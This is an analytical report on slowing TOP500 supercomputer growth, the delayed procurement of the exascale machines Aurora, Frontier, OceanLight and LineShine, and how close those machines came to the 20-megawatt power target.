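The entry level of the November 2026 TOP500 list rose by 7.3 percent in six months, or about 15 percent per year. This is the same slow rate as in the previous seven years, so it gives no sign of a recovery. Over the same six months, the speed needed for the top 50 rose by 12 percent and the speed needed for the top 100 by 4 percent, according to ServerNews's *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю* (2026). TOP500 (2026) cited rising thresholds in the lower ranks as a sign of continued growth.

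### Fewer new systems

Until 2012, each list had about 190 new systems, so the whole list turned over in about 1.3 years, and the average system was 1.26 years old. The November 2020 list had the fewest new systems since the list began. ServeTheHome's *Top500 June 2022 Our New Systems Analysis Top Shuffle but Little Change* (2022) called the list on which Frontier first appeared "relatively meager" outside the top ten. Its *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) counted nine new systems in the top 25 and put turnover in the other 475 places at 8 percent, or about 47 new systems in total. At the November 2026 rate of 27 new systems per list, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years.

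The number of newcomers largely determines how fast the entry level rises. If 190 fast machines join the list and nobody withdraws an old one, the former No. 310 becomes the new No. 500. In June 2026 the No. 312 system ran at 4.66 petaflop/s. With 190 fast newcomers, the entry level would have risen by about 75 percent in November, but it actually rose by 7.3 percent. Low turnover and slow growth at the bottom are therefore nearly the same observation, so neither explains the other.

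Lists averaged 190 new systems each until 2012, which is hard to reconcile with The Next Platform's claim that turnover slowed when performance growth did in 2008. More likely, buyers kept replacing machines as often as before after 2008 but added few sockets to each new one, and after 2012 they also began replacing machines less often. The average could still hide some decline in turnover before 2012.

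Systems are staying in service longer. In June 2026, 62 systems on the list still used Nvidia's Ampere generation of chips, which dates from 2020. When turnover was high, faster machines pushed a typical system off the list long before its owner retired it, but now many systems stay on the list until their owners switch them off.

These retirements further slow the growth of the entry level, because each one lets a slower machine stay on the list. The last system in June 2026 had been No. 476 six months earlier, so it had dropped only 24 places. But June must have had considerably more than 27 new systems, because TOP500 called November's 27 the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The difference must come from machines that left the list from higher ranks, most likely because their owners had retired them.

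### Power, money and chips

Several explanations assume that buyers really did acquire less computing power than the old trend implied. The list's data can test some of them.

A limit on power fits the 2008 slowdown well. Before 2008, performance grew by a factor of 1.91 per year. If energy efficiency improved by Simon's factor of 1.5 per year, the power of a typical machine grew by a factor of 1.91 / 1.5, or about 1.27, per year, close to the measured growth in sockets. After 2008, performance grew by a factor of 1.55 per year, so the same estimate gives power growth of only 1.55 / 1.5, or about 1.03, per year.

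A spending limit fits the data just as well. Sockets cost money to buy and run, so a limit on either expense would restrict their number. Growth of 7 percent per year is about what a slowly rising budget would buy at constant prices, and a faster-rising budget would buy the same number if processors became more expensive. The list does not record prices. Strohmaier and colleagues wrote that people often ask for data on costs and power, but that collecting them would first require a precise and consistent definition. Flat budgets and more expensive chips are therefore both plausible causes, but nobody can separate them using the TOP500 alone.

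Limits on electrical power cannot explain the slow growth of the No. 500 system since 2019. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, was No. 445 in June 2026 with 3.05 petaflop/s and drew 46 kilowatts, less than half of what one rack would draw in the DARPA panel's design. Many universities and companies could supply that much electricity, and roughly 60 of Nvidia's H100-class chips are enough to reach the list.

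The editors could rule out slower progress in chips as a cause of the 2008 slowdown, but it is now a more credible cause of slower growth among some buyers. Nvidia's newer chips are slower than the H100 at native 64-bit arithmetic, so a laboratory that replaced its H100s with the same number of B300s would fall down the list. This does not apply to every manufacturer, as LineShine's processors show.

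The Next Platform suggested another cause in its article on the "calm" before exascale. It argued that the prospect of exascale machines led users to hold back their budgets until the investment in new technology paid off. If buyers had only been waiting, growth should have overtaken the old trend once the new technology was on sale, but it has not. Between June 2024 and November 2026 the sum grew by a factor of 1.43 per year, the same as its average since 2015, and the No. 500 system by a factor of 1.13. Waiting may have contributed to the lull of 2013 to 2015, but it does not explain the slow growth of the following decade.

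The most recent explanation is that AI companies are competing for the same chips. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, connects the record low in new systems with AI data centers absorbing new hardware. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026) likewise describes investment moving to AI. If AI demand raises prices or lengthens waiting times, laboratories will buy less, and the slowdown in scientific computing is real. But AI companies could also buy many chips without taking any from laboratories, and their systems would still be missing from the list. The count of 27 new systems does not show which is happening, because either would leave the list with few new systems.

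### Machines missing from the list

If owners left a constant share of systems off the list, its totals would be lower but would grow at the same rate. The trend is biased only if owners become more or less willing to submit their systems.

A drop in submissions is a poor explanation for the 2008 slowdown. The editors found that the number of sockets per machine was growing more slowly, and fewer submissions would not by itself make the submitted machines smaller. Turnover on the list was also still high. A drop in submissions fits the slowdown after 2019 better, because the No. 500 system fell below its trend but the list's total performance did not. That is the pattern to expect when many ordinary machines are not submitted but most of the largest ones are.

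China supplied many of the ordinary machines. It had 227 systems on the list in November 2019, nearly half the total, according to CDRinfo. It had 30 by June 2026, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and 18 by that November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Only 27 machines in all left the list between June and November, when China had a net loss of 12. James (2026), in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, described LineShine's arrival as the end of years of Chinese absence, but older Chinese machines had stayed on the list in shrinking numbers.

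Most of the roughly 200 Chinese systems that disappeared from the list were probably in the lower ranks. In November 2019 the 118 American systems supplied 37.8 percent of the list's total speed, which made them about twice as fast on average as the other systems. The disappearance of the Chinese systems would therefore affect turnover and the entry level much more than total speed. The absence of China's unlisted exascale machines would mainly affect total speed.

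The June 2026 list gives a rough idea of how much the missing Chinese systems matter. If 188 unlisted machines in China were all faster than the No. 312 system, that system would be the true No. 500, at 4.66 petaflop/s, and the annual growth factor since 2019 would be 1.24 instead of 1.15. On a logarithmic scale, this recovers only about a quarter of the fall from the earlier factor of 1.55. Even this estimate may be too high, because China may not have replaced all its old machines with ones that fast.

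For performance at No. 500 to keep growing by a factor of 1.55 per year, the system in that position would have had to reach 22 petaflop/s by June 2026. The No. 100 system on that month's list ran at that speed, so the old rate would hold only if there were 400 unlisted machines at least that fast.

AI operators could easily own that many. A machine with about 500 H100 chips would reach 22 petaflop/s if it achieved the same fraction of its peak on HPL as Eagle, Microsoft's system on the list. Four hundred such machines would need 200,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI operators have installed the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. That figure overstates their capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, since it counts newer chips by their speed on AI work, and it doesn't show how the operators have connected the chips. Still, 200,000 chips would be less than 2 percent of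 the total.

These operators have little reason to submit. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running HPL as a distraction for the owners of private clusters. The benchmark also puts their hardware at a disadvantage. In June 2026, SoftBank's CHIE-4, built from Nvidia's B200 chips, was 24 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL, compared with about nine times for El Capitan. CHIE-4 ranked 21st on the TOP500 and seventh on HPL-MxP. AI operators are therefore underrepresented on the list, although SoftBank and Microsoft did submit their machines.

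The TOP500 organizers accept that the list no longer shows where growth is happening. 翁 reports that in November 2026 they said growth had moved to "AI factories", and from capability systems, which laboratories buy to solve the largest single problems, to capacity systems, which handle many jobs at once.

Longer service lives and the decline in Chinese submissions probably explain why the entry level first flattened better than AI clusters do. Turnover had already reached a record low in November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT set off the largest wave of AI construction. AI operators probably account for more of the gap that has opened since.

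The sum is less sensitive to missing machines of ordinary size, but leaving out large AI clusters could distort it too. Eagle accounts for about 3 percent of the total, and adding 35 unlisted clusters of the same size would double it.

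## Procurement records: how the exascale machines came late

The U.S. Department of Energy awarded the contract for Frontier in May 2019, about a month before the trend line had forecast a finished exaflop machine. Most of Frontier's delay therefore came before anyone had ordered it, and parts shortages and debugging later added less than a year. Aurora, the other American exascale machine then under contract, slipped further because Intel could not make the promised chips on time. Two Chinese machines probably reached an exaflop in 2021, which would reduce the forecast error from three years to less than two.

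### Aurora: one name, two machines

The U.S. Department of Energy (2015) announced Aurora on April 9 of that year as a $200 million computer for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. *Introducing Aurora*, a press release from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), gave a peak speed of 180 petaflop/s and a delivery date of 2018. Intel was the main contractor, and Cray was to assemble the machine.

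The design called for more than 50,000 of Intel's Knights Hill processors, general-purpose chips with many cores. According to WikiChip, Intel first planned to deliver Knights Hill in 2016 but delayed it to 2017 because of trouble with its new 10-nanometer manufacturing process. Intel dropped the chip in November 2017 (Feldman, 2017, *Intel Dumps Knights Hill, Future of Xeon Phi Product Line Uncertain*).

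In a statement quoted in WikiChip Fuse's *Intel axes Knights Hill, plans a new microarchitecture for exascale*, Intel presented the cancellation as a step toward something better, citing the department's plan to deploy a first US exascale system by 2021. The Next Platform's later *First Look At Oak Ridge's "Frontier" Exascaler, Contrasted To Argonne's "Aurora"* blamed the cancellation on the 10-nanometer process and on Argonne's wish for a design that could better combine AI with simulation. These explanations are compatible, since the chip's delay gave both sides a reason to start over.

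The replacement contract came in March 2019 and was worth more than $500 million, according to R&D World's *U.S. Department of Energy and Intel to Deliver First Exascale Supercomputer* (2019). ALCF promised one exaflop/s in 2021 from a new Intel processor and a new Intel GPU. The Next Platform described that figure as a peak speed, not an HPL score.

Both of Aurora's chips were late. In July 2020 Intel disclosed a delay of about six months in its 7-nanometer process, which it planned to use for the GPU. Tom's Hardware's *US Government's Aurora Supercomputer Delayed Due to Intel's 7nm Setback* reported that Barbara Helland, who ran the department's computing research program, had confirmed that Aurora would slip. Data Center Dynamics' *DOE confirms Aurora delayed, Frontier will be first exascale supercomputer* reported that Under Secretary Paul Dabbar then said Frontier would come first. The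 general-purpose processor slipped in 2021. Workers finished installing Aurora's 10,624 blades in June 2023, Cooper wrote for the trade site ExecutiveBiz. In May 2024 HPE, which built the machine, announced it as the second exascale system (*Hewlett Packard Enterprise delivers second exascale supercomputer Aurora*). Its HPL score is 1.012 exaflop/s.

Aurora arrived six years after its first delivery date and three years after its second. The first date was for a different machine, so it is more accurate to say that the department lost a machine of 180 petaflop/s and received an exascale machine three years late. The finished Aurora has a peak of 1.98 exaflop/s, 11 times that of the 2015 design. Over six years, that is a factor of about 1.5 per year, close to the actual growth of the No. 1 system over the same period.

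The delay also cost Intel money. The company took a $300 million write-off in its federal business in late 2021, and The Next Platform inferred that Argonne was getting a large discount. A discount would mean that Intel paid for part of the delay, but neither Intel nor Argonne had confirmed one.

### A technical failure at one supplier

Intel's trouble was technical, but it did not reflect a general halt in chipmaking. AMD, which designed Frontier's chips, had its processors made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose 7-nanometer process was already working.

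Industry analysts disagreed about how much blame Intel deserved. In insideHPC's *Exascale Exasperation* (2020), Addison Snell of Intersect360 Research complained of "a plague of delays and decommitments" and wanted the department to insist on delivery in mid-2021, with Nvidia's GPUs if necessary. Karl Freund of Moor Insights & Strategy doubted that switching GPUs would work, because the design linked processor and GPU too closely. Bob Sorensen of Hyperion Research thought some delay was normal, and that a program in which every machine arrived on time would be too cautious. Helland said much the same, and her department had built spare time and money into its budgets.

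The department had also spread its risk. Freund thought the department had kept Intel on Aurora partly because AMD had won the other exascale contracts. Only one of the projects had to succeed for the department to get a first exaflop machine, so Aurora's three-year delay postponed the milestone by a year at most.

### Frontier: missing parts and a debugging option

Frontier's history is better documented, though mostly by the people who built the machine. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier* gives a price of $600 million and a planned delivery date of July 2021. Cray won the contract in 2019, and HPE bought Cray later that year. In May 2021, OLCF's *Pioneering Frontier* still gave 2021 as the year of delivery and 2022 as the year of full operation.

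By the end of 2020, many suppliers were quoting waiting times 6 to 12 months longer than before. In the talk *Update on Exascale Systems*, project director Whitt (2022) counted shortages in 167 of the machine's 685 kinds of parts, or more than 2 million pieces. The team could get most of its processors and GPUs because it had ordered early and could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government give certain orders priority. Cheap parts, such as voltage regulators, were harder to find. In mid-July 2021, HPE had enough of one oscillator, a timing component for the network boards, to build only 63 of the 74 cabinets, and finding the remaining 8,000 oscillators took three more weeks.

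The last cabinet reached Oak Ridge on October 18, 2021, about three months late. This delay agrees with the estimate in insideHPC's *Getting to Exascale Day 2022 with an Exascale System Wasn't Easy* (2022).

Getting the assembled machine to work took another seven months. Individual nodes ran well, but the full system was slow and kept crashing. By May 13, 2022, the deadline for the June TOP500, its best HPL result was 614 petaflop/s, enough for first place but barely half the speed the team expected. The machine's power use followed a sawtooth pattern that repeated every four minutes, but only when all the nodes ran together.

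Phil Roth, a performance analyst, found that messages from higher-numbered processors took longer to handle. A software library had a debugging option switched on by default, which made each recipient search the list of senders one by one. With the option off, Frontier reached 939.8 petaflop/s on May 26 and 1.1 exaflop/s the next morning, and the TOP500 editors accepted the late result.

The parts shortage probably did not delay Frontier's exaflop result on the TOP500, since a result in late February instead of late May would still have first appeared on the June 2022 list. Scientists had to wait longer for regular access. In October 2022 the laboratory was still dealing with failures in many kinds of parts, which Whitt considered fairly normal for a new machine, according to insideHPC's *Frontier Testing and Tuning Problems Downplayed by Oak Ridge* (2022). Full operation began in April 2023,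 almost four years after the trend line's date.

### Two Chinese machines in 2021

China had three exascale designs in development and wanted at least one finished in 2020 (TOP500, *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype*). Its goal was an exaflop of peak speed (TOP500, *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes*). The director of the supercomputing center in Jinan expected the full Sunway system between mid-2020 and mid-2021 (TOP500, *Prototypes of China's Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities*).

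In October 2021 The Next Platform reported that this machine, Sunway OceanLight, had run Linpack in March at 1.05 exaflop/s. The article, archived as *More analysis "Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?"*, relied on an anonymous source in the United States, who said a second machine, Tianhe-3, had nearly matched that speed. The following month The Next Platform said it had first heard of the results in April from a contact at a Chinese facility who was unhappy that the work would go unrecognized.

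David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, gave a second account at a conference that November. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* reports that he confirmed the OceanLight figure and gave 1.3 exaflop/s for Tianhe-3. But he described the Tianhe-3 result as its first Linpack run and said he had heard of it only two days earlier. An earlier test on an incomplete machine could reconcile his account with the March date for Tianhe-3, but that date is less well supported than OceanLight's.

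Tom's Hardware doubted the Linpack scores in *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers*. It pointed to *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), in which a quantum-circuit simulation on OceanLight ran at 1.2 exaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Many chips are about twice as fast in 32-bit as in 64-bit arithmetic, so a machine that scored 1.05 exaflop/s on Linpack, a 64-bit test, might seem capable of more than 1.2 exaflop/s in 32-bit.

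The chip's specifications largely remove this objection. Liu and colleagues give a peak of 4.7 teraflop/s for a third of a processor, or 14.1 for the whole processor. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) lists 13.8 teraflop/s for the same processor in 64-bit arithmetic. So the chip seems to run almost no faster with 32-bit numbers, and 1.2 exaflop/s is a high score for it.

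The same specifications make the Linpack figure of 1.05 exaflop/s plausible. With 102,400 to 107,520 processors, OceanLight has a 64-bit peak of 1.4 to 1.5 exaflop/s, so the Linpack figure is 71 to 74 percent of peak. OceanLight's predecessor, Sunway TaihuLight, achieved 74 percent.

It is well established that OceanLight exists and has a peak speed above an exaflop, and an HPL speed above an exaflop is likely. The March 2021 date of the reported runs depends on anonymous sources. Dongarra told the South China Morning Post, in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, that the machines existed but that their performance "remains a mystery" without benchmark runs. A Chinese scientist told the newspaper that institutions had "indefinitely halted" sharing data with the list because of trade friction. In April 2021, a month after the reported runs, the United States had put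 the organizations behind both machines on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. China's own ranking for 2024 named no exascale machine either, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*.

If OceanLight did reach 1.05 exaflop/s in March 2021, the first exaflop came 21 months, rather than three years, after the trend line's date of June 2019. The line had risen to about 3 exaflop/s by then, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 2.9, compared with 6.0 when Frontier appeared. Meuer's date of November 2018 would be a little over two years early.

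The gap may have been smaller in 2019 as well. Data Center Dynamics, citing HPCwire, says China provisionally submitted two machines that year, at about 260 and 315 petaflop/s, and withdrew them before publication. The faster one was twice as fast as Summit, and with it at No. 1, the trend line's prediction of an exaflop would have been 3.2 times too high instead of 6.7. The slowdown at the top of the list was real either way, but the published No. 1 series makes it look larger than it was.

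### Exaflops at lower precision

Some earlier claims to an exaflop relied on lower-precision arithmetic. In 2018 a genomics code on Summit performed more than 10^18 operations per second in mixed precision. Fugaku passed an exaflop on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP in 2020 and now has a score of 2.0 exaflop/s. The 2008 forecasts of the date were about right if mixed-precision results count.

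The looser definition changes what the trend line measured, though, because hardware built for low precision gives a machine a large one-time gain that the earlier points did not include. At the old growth rate, Fugaku's 4.5-fold gain on HPL-MxP equals 2.4 years of growth, and El Capitan's ninefold gain equals 3.5 years, about as much as the forecast error. Changing the benchmark can therefore remove the error without improving the forecast.

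The Next Platform complained of even weaker claims to exascale, from centers that counted theoretical peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic and countries that added up the speeds of all their computers. It counted a system as exascale only if it was a single networked machine with an exaflop of 64-bit peak speed.

### The machines that followed

El Capitan, at Livermore, uses AMD chips that combine a general-purpose processor and a GPU in one package. In 2020 its builders expected to switch it on in 2023, according to ITPro's *HPE partners with AMD for El Capitan nuclear weapons supercomputer*. A year later NNSA described the project as "on schedule" for production by May 2024 in its evaluation of the laboratory, *FY2021 LLNL PER*. Part of the difference between the two dates may be the time between switching a machine on and putting it into regular use. El Capitan took first place on the TOP500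 in November 2024.

JUPITER, Europe's first exascale machine, uses Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which also pair a CPU with a GPU. It is at Jülich, the home institution of Lippert, Simon's opponent in the exascale bet.

Hardware development for LineShine, the first Chinese exascale machine on the TOP500 list, began in 2023, and the machine reached first place in June 2026, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). Instead of using GPUs, its designers built matrix multiplication units into each LX2 processor, which has a 64-bit peak of 60.3 teraflop/s, almost as much as Nvidia's H100.

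In 2021, Kahaner said that the same center in Shenzhen had planned a two-exaflop/s system for 2022, using Chinese processors based on AMD designs, but that US export restrictions would probably delay it. LineShine reached that speed four years after the planned date, with a different chip. It may not be a direct replacement for the planned system, since *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes another Chinese exascale machine, CNIS, with 45,056 accelerators. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC'26*, noted that CNIS and OceanLight were still missing from the list.

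| Machine | First exaflop on HPL | Score then (exaflop/s) | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway OceanLight | March 2021, unconfirmed | 1.05 | Chinese many-core processors |
| Tianhe-3 | By November 2021, unconfirmed | 1.3 | Chinese Arm processors and accelerators |
| Frontier | May 2022 | 1.10 | AMD processors and GPUs |
| Aurora | May 2024 | 1.01 | Intel processors and GPUs |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | 1.74 | AMD combined processor-GPU chips |
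| JUPITER | By November 2025 | 1.00 | Nvidia combined processor-GPU chips |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2.20 | Chinese Arm processors |

### Money and technology as causes

The parts shortage began in late 2020, so it cannot explain why no exaflop machine existed in 2019. The cancellation of Knights Hill cannot explain it either, because the machine Argonne lost would have had less than a fifth of an exaflop. The main cause must be whatever kept laboratories from ordering an exaflop machine earlier.

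The contracts are not enough to separate money neatly from technology as causes of the delay, because a buyer can make up for worse technology by spending more. The first Aurora contract worked out to $1.1 million per petaflop/s of peak speed. At that price, a machine with a peak speed of one exaflop/s would have cost about $1.1 billion in 2018, and Whitt's figures imply that it would have drawn about 65 megawatts if built like Summit. A government willing to spend more than five times the price limit set in 2009 and use three times the power limit could probably have had one close to the forecast date.

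Better chips lowered the price of computing, but the department also raised its budget. Frontier and El Capitan each cost about $600 million, three times the old limit of $200 million. At Frontier's price per petaflop/s, the old limit would have bought about 370 petaflop/s in 2022, so the first American exaflop would have come even later without the larger budget.

Money seems to have been less of an obstacle after the exascale program began. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the National Strategic Computing Initiative in 2021. According to HPCwire's *GAO Assesses National Strategic Computing Initiative Progress* (2021), the exascale program was the initiative's biggest success, and tasks without a budget were among its biggest problems.

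A supplier's failure can also help a project. Al Geist, Frontier's chief technology officer, recalled that Oak Ridge had planned to use an Intel chip in Titan, an earlier machine, until Intel canceled the chip. The laboratory then gambled on GPUs, a decision he credits with leading to Frontier. Oak Ridge might have chosen GPUs even if Intel had delivered.

Such comparisons are only suggestive because there are so few machines, and several share a buyer or a chip supplier. The accounts also come largely from people with something to defend. Formal reviews can have this problem too. GAO's *High-Performance Computing* (2021) found that the contractor managing the purchase of El Capitan had also carried out the analysis of alternatives, which was supposed to be independent. Contracts exist only for machines that someone decided to buy, so they give little direct evidence about the years before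 2019, when most of the delay arose.

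## Power measurements: how close machines came to 20 megawatts

Frontier drew 21.1 megawatts in June 2022, when it became the first exaflop machine on the TOP500. That was 5.5 percent over the 20-megawatt limit, but Frontier ran at 1.102 exaflop/s. At the same efficiency, a machine running at exactly one exaflop/s would have drawn 19.1 megawatts. Frontier therefore reached the target's implied efficiency of 50 gigaflops per watt on its first listing. It went over 20 megawatts because Oak Ridge had bought a bigger machine than the target required. In November 2025, JUPITER, in Germany, became the first listed exaflop machine to draw less than 20 megawatts.

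### The five exaflop machines

The table combines Frontier's 2022 result with figures from the June 2026 list. Those figures were still current in November, when TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the ten leading systems. The last column is the power drawn during the HPL run divided by peak speed. No machine reaches its peak speed, so these values are somewhat lower than the actual energy per operation.

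| Machine | HPL speed (exaflop/s) | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflops per watt | Picojoules per operation on HPL | Picojoules per operation at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52.1 | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 29.7 | 60.9 | 16.4 | 10.5 |
| Frontier, 2026 list | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55.0 | 18.2 | 12.0 |
| Frontier, 2022 list | 1.102 | 21.1 | 52.2 | 19.1 | 12.5 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26.2 | 38.2 | 19.5 |
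| JUPITER | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 15.8 | 12.9 |

Four of the five machines beat 50 gigaflops per watt, but only JUPITER stays within 20 megawatts. Most buyers used the better efficiency to get more speed instead of a smaller electricity bill. LineShine draws more than twice the 20-megawatt limit, which would cost about $42 million a year at the 2009 workshop's price of $1 million per megawatt-year.

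JUPITER's smaller size also helps explain its low power. When it reached an exaflop, the three exaflop machines already on the list drew between 24.6 and 38.7 megawatts, according to TOP500 (2025), and all of Frontier's earlier exaflop results had needed at least 21 megawatts. But JUPITER's builders stopped at exactly one exaflop/s. El Capitan would draw 16.4 megawatts if it were scaled down to that speed at its present efficiency.

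Aurora is much less efficient than the others, partly because it ran HPL at only 51 percent of its peak speed, while JUPITER reached 82 percent. If Aurora had also reached 82 percent at the same power, its efficiency would have been about 42 gigaflops per watt, closing roughly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest is because Aurora's hardware uses more energy per operation even when measured by peak speed. JASON used peak speed when it judged the target feasible, and by that measure Aurora just meets the target, at 19.5 picojoules per operation.

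Frontier became more efficient after its debut. Its HPL speed rose 23 percent between the two results in the table, while its power rose 17 percent. The later run used only about 4 percent more cores, so most of the extra speed came from better use of the same hardware.

### What the measurement leaves out

The TOP500 power figure is the computer's average power draw over the HPL run. It excludes the plant that chills or pumps the cooling water, as well as most losses in the building's electrical supply. DARPA's 20-megawatt limit also covered only computing equipment, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The Department of Energy's planners, however, included cooling and power distribution in their cost estimate.

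On that stricter reading, JUPITER would still be within the limit if cooling and distribution added no more than 27 percent to its power consumption. The 2022 Frontier, scaled down to one exaflop/s, would have had room for only about 4 percent. Whether Frontier's technology met the target therefore depends on how much power cooling and distribution used, which the list does not record.

The measurement boundary also favors liquid cooling. The fans in an air-cooled server count toward the machine's power because they are inside it. With liquid cooling, pumps and chillers outside the machine do some of that work, and their power isn't counted. Some of the improvement since 2008, probably a small part, comes from this change in what is counted.

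Average power is a poor guide to the electrical supply a laboratory has to install, which must cover the machine's highest demand. That may be why the Exascale Computing Project described Frontier as using less than 30 megawatts, a much looser figure than the one on the list. The measurement rules also let owners meter part of a machine and scale up the result. Reporting power is optional, and Microsoft gives no figure for Eagle.

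### Efficiency since Roadrunner

Roadrunner managed 0.44 gigaflops per watt in 2008, so an exaflop at its efficiency would have taken 2.3 gigawatts.

| Machine | Year | Gigaflops per watt | Power for one exaflop/s (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 0.44 | 2,290 |
| Livermore's Blue Gene | 2012 | 2.0 | 500 |
| Fugaku | 2020 | 14.8 | 68 |
| Frontier | 2022 | 52.2 | 19 |
| JUPITER | 2025 | 63.3 | 16 |
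| KAIROS | 2026 | 73.3 | 14 |

From Roadrunner to Frontier, efficiency improved 120-fold in 14 years, or by a factor of 1.41 per year. In 2010, Simon had put the historical rate at 1.5. At that rate, efficiency would have risen from Roadrunner's level to 50 gigaflops per watt by early 2020, a little over two years before Frontier reached it. So efficiency was somewhat closer to its trend line than speed was. Frontier reached that efficiency two years before the 2024 date in the chart that JASON reproduced.

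The Green500, a companion to the TOP500, ranks the same machines by HPL speed per watt, which helps date when the 20-megawatt target became reachable. In November 2021 its leader, a small Japanese machine called MN-3, reached about 39 gigaflops per watt. An exaflop at that efficiency would have taken about 25 megawatts. The first systems above 50 gigaflops per watt, the efficiency needed for an exaflop at 20 megawatts, appeared in June 2022 and included Frontier. A government with enough money could perhaps have bought an exaflop machine in 2019, but apparently not one that ran on 20 megawatts.

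Progress since then has been slow. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, led the Green500 in June 2026 with 73.28 gigaflops per watt. The annual improvement factor falls to 1.33 when measured from Roadrunner to KAIROS, and it was only 1.09 between Frontier's debut and KAIROS. TOP500 reported that JEDI, a German test system, was No. 1 for the second time in November 2024. JEDI still led in mid-2025 with 72.73 gigaflops per watt, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500 as Chinese HPC*, and the best figure rose by less than 1 percent over the next year.

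A likely reason is that chipmakers have shifted their effort to lower-precision arithmetic. The top ten systems on the June 2026 Green500 all use either Nvidia's Hopper GPUs or AMD's MI300A. None uses Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are slower at native 64-bit arithmetic.

KAIROS's lead is also smaller than it looks. Dividing its HPL speed by its listed power of 46 kilowatts gives about 66 gigaflops per watt, not the Green500's 73, probably because the Green500 accepts a separate run tuned to save energy, typically at a lower clock speed. The Green500 figure is higher than this simple ratio for eight of the nine top-ten machines that list their power. The gap is largest for Capella, in Dresden, which has 68 on the Green500 and 54 by division. The exaflop machines' figures match the simple ratio, and by that measure KAIROS is only 5 percent more efficient than JUPITER.

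That 5 percent shows roughly how much efficiency is lost to size alone, because the two machines use the same processors and the same kind of network, while JUPITER is 328 times as fast. TOP500 notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly as otherwise identical systems get larger. Other pairs show similar losses. El Capitan is 8 percent less efficient than Portage, which uses the same chips and has 1/74 of its speed, and Frontier is 3 percent less efficient than Eni's HPC6. Connecting tens of thousands of chips turned out to be a minor part of the energy problem, at least for HPL.

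### Why the efficiency target was hard

Until about 2005, much of the improvement in energy efficiency came from lower voltage. According to JASON, supply voltage fell from about 5 volts to about 1 volt in the decade after 1995. Because energy per operation scales with the square of voltage, this cut it 25-fold, or by a factor of 1.38 per year. Supercomputers' energy efficiency improved only slightly faster than that between Roadrunner and Frontier, even though Frontier's designers could no longer get such gains from lower voltage.

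As a result, shrinking transistors saved much less energy than before. Halving both the size of a circuit's features and its voltage had cut the energy of each switching event by a factor of eight, but halving the features at a fixed voltage cuts it only by a factor of two.

Leakage was the main obstacle to lowering the voltage further. As transistors shrank, their insulating layers became thinner and more current leaked through the transistors when they were supposed to be off, until they no longer switched reliably. Manufacturers also stopped raising clock speeds because of heat. JASON noted that air has trouble cooling a chip at about 100 watts per square centimeter.

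Kogge's 2009 slides quantified the change using the semiconductor industry's roadmap. Circuit energy had fallen about 330-fold by the 90-nanometer generation of chips, when voltage leveled off, and the roadmap projected a further 15-fold reduction. Roadrunner's chips already belonged to roughly the 90-nanometer generation. Even if manufacturers delivered all of that 15-fold reduction by the time of Frontier, designers still had to find another factor of eight in how the machine used its circuits.

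### Where the rest of the gain came from

Doing more arithmetic with each instruction saved a large amount of energy. A general-purpose core spends most of its energy fetching and decoding instructions and tracking their operands. The DARPA panel's strawman design spread the roughly 15 picojoules needed to read an instruction over four arithmetic units. Frontier's GPUs apply each instruction to 64 sets of numbers, which would reduce that energy to about 0.2 picojoules per operation.

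LineShine has no GPUs, but its designers used the same idea. Cozma gives a 64-bit speed of 60.3 teraflop/s for each 304-core LX2 processor at 1.55 gigahertz, or 128 operations per core per clock cycle, most of them from the matrix units. The cores in Fugaku, the last No. 1 system without accelerators, perform 32. LineShine is 3.5 times as efficient as Fugaku on HPL, though part of that gain must come from six years of better manufacturing.

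LineShine's clock speed is also almost exactly the 1.5 gigahertz that the DARPA panel chose in 2008 so that its chips could run at a low voltage.

JASON estimated that getting one bit from an ordinary memory chip in 2013 took about 30 picojoules, including about 20 to drive the signal along the wires between the chip and the processor. At that rate, a GPU reading 200 gigabytes per second used 50 watts for memory access. Laboratory circuits could already send a bit off a chip using 1 or 2 picojoules. The memory chip also wasted energy internally, because each access opened a row of about 8,000 bits to deliver a small part of them. JASON thought that a smaller row could cut the energy used in this step by a factor of 32. It expected the total for ordinary memory to fall to between 5 and 10 picojoules per bit by 2020.

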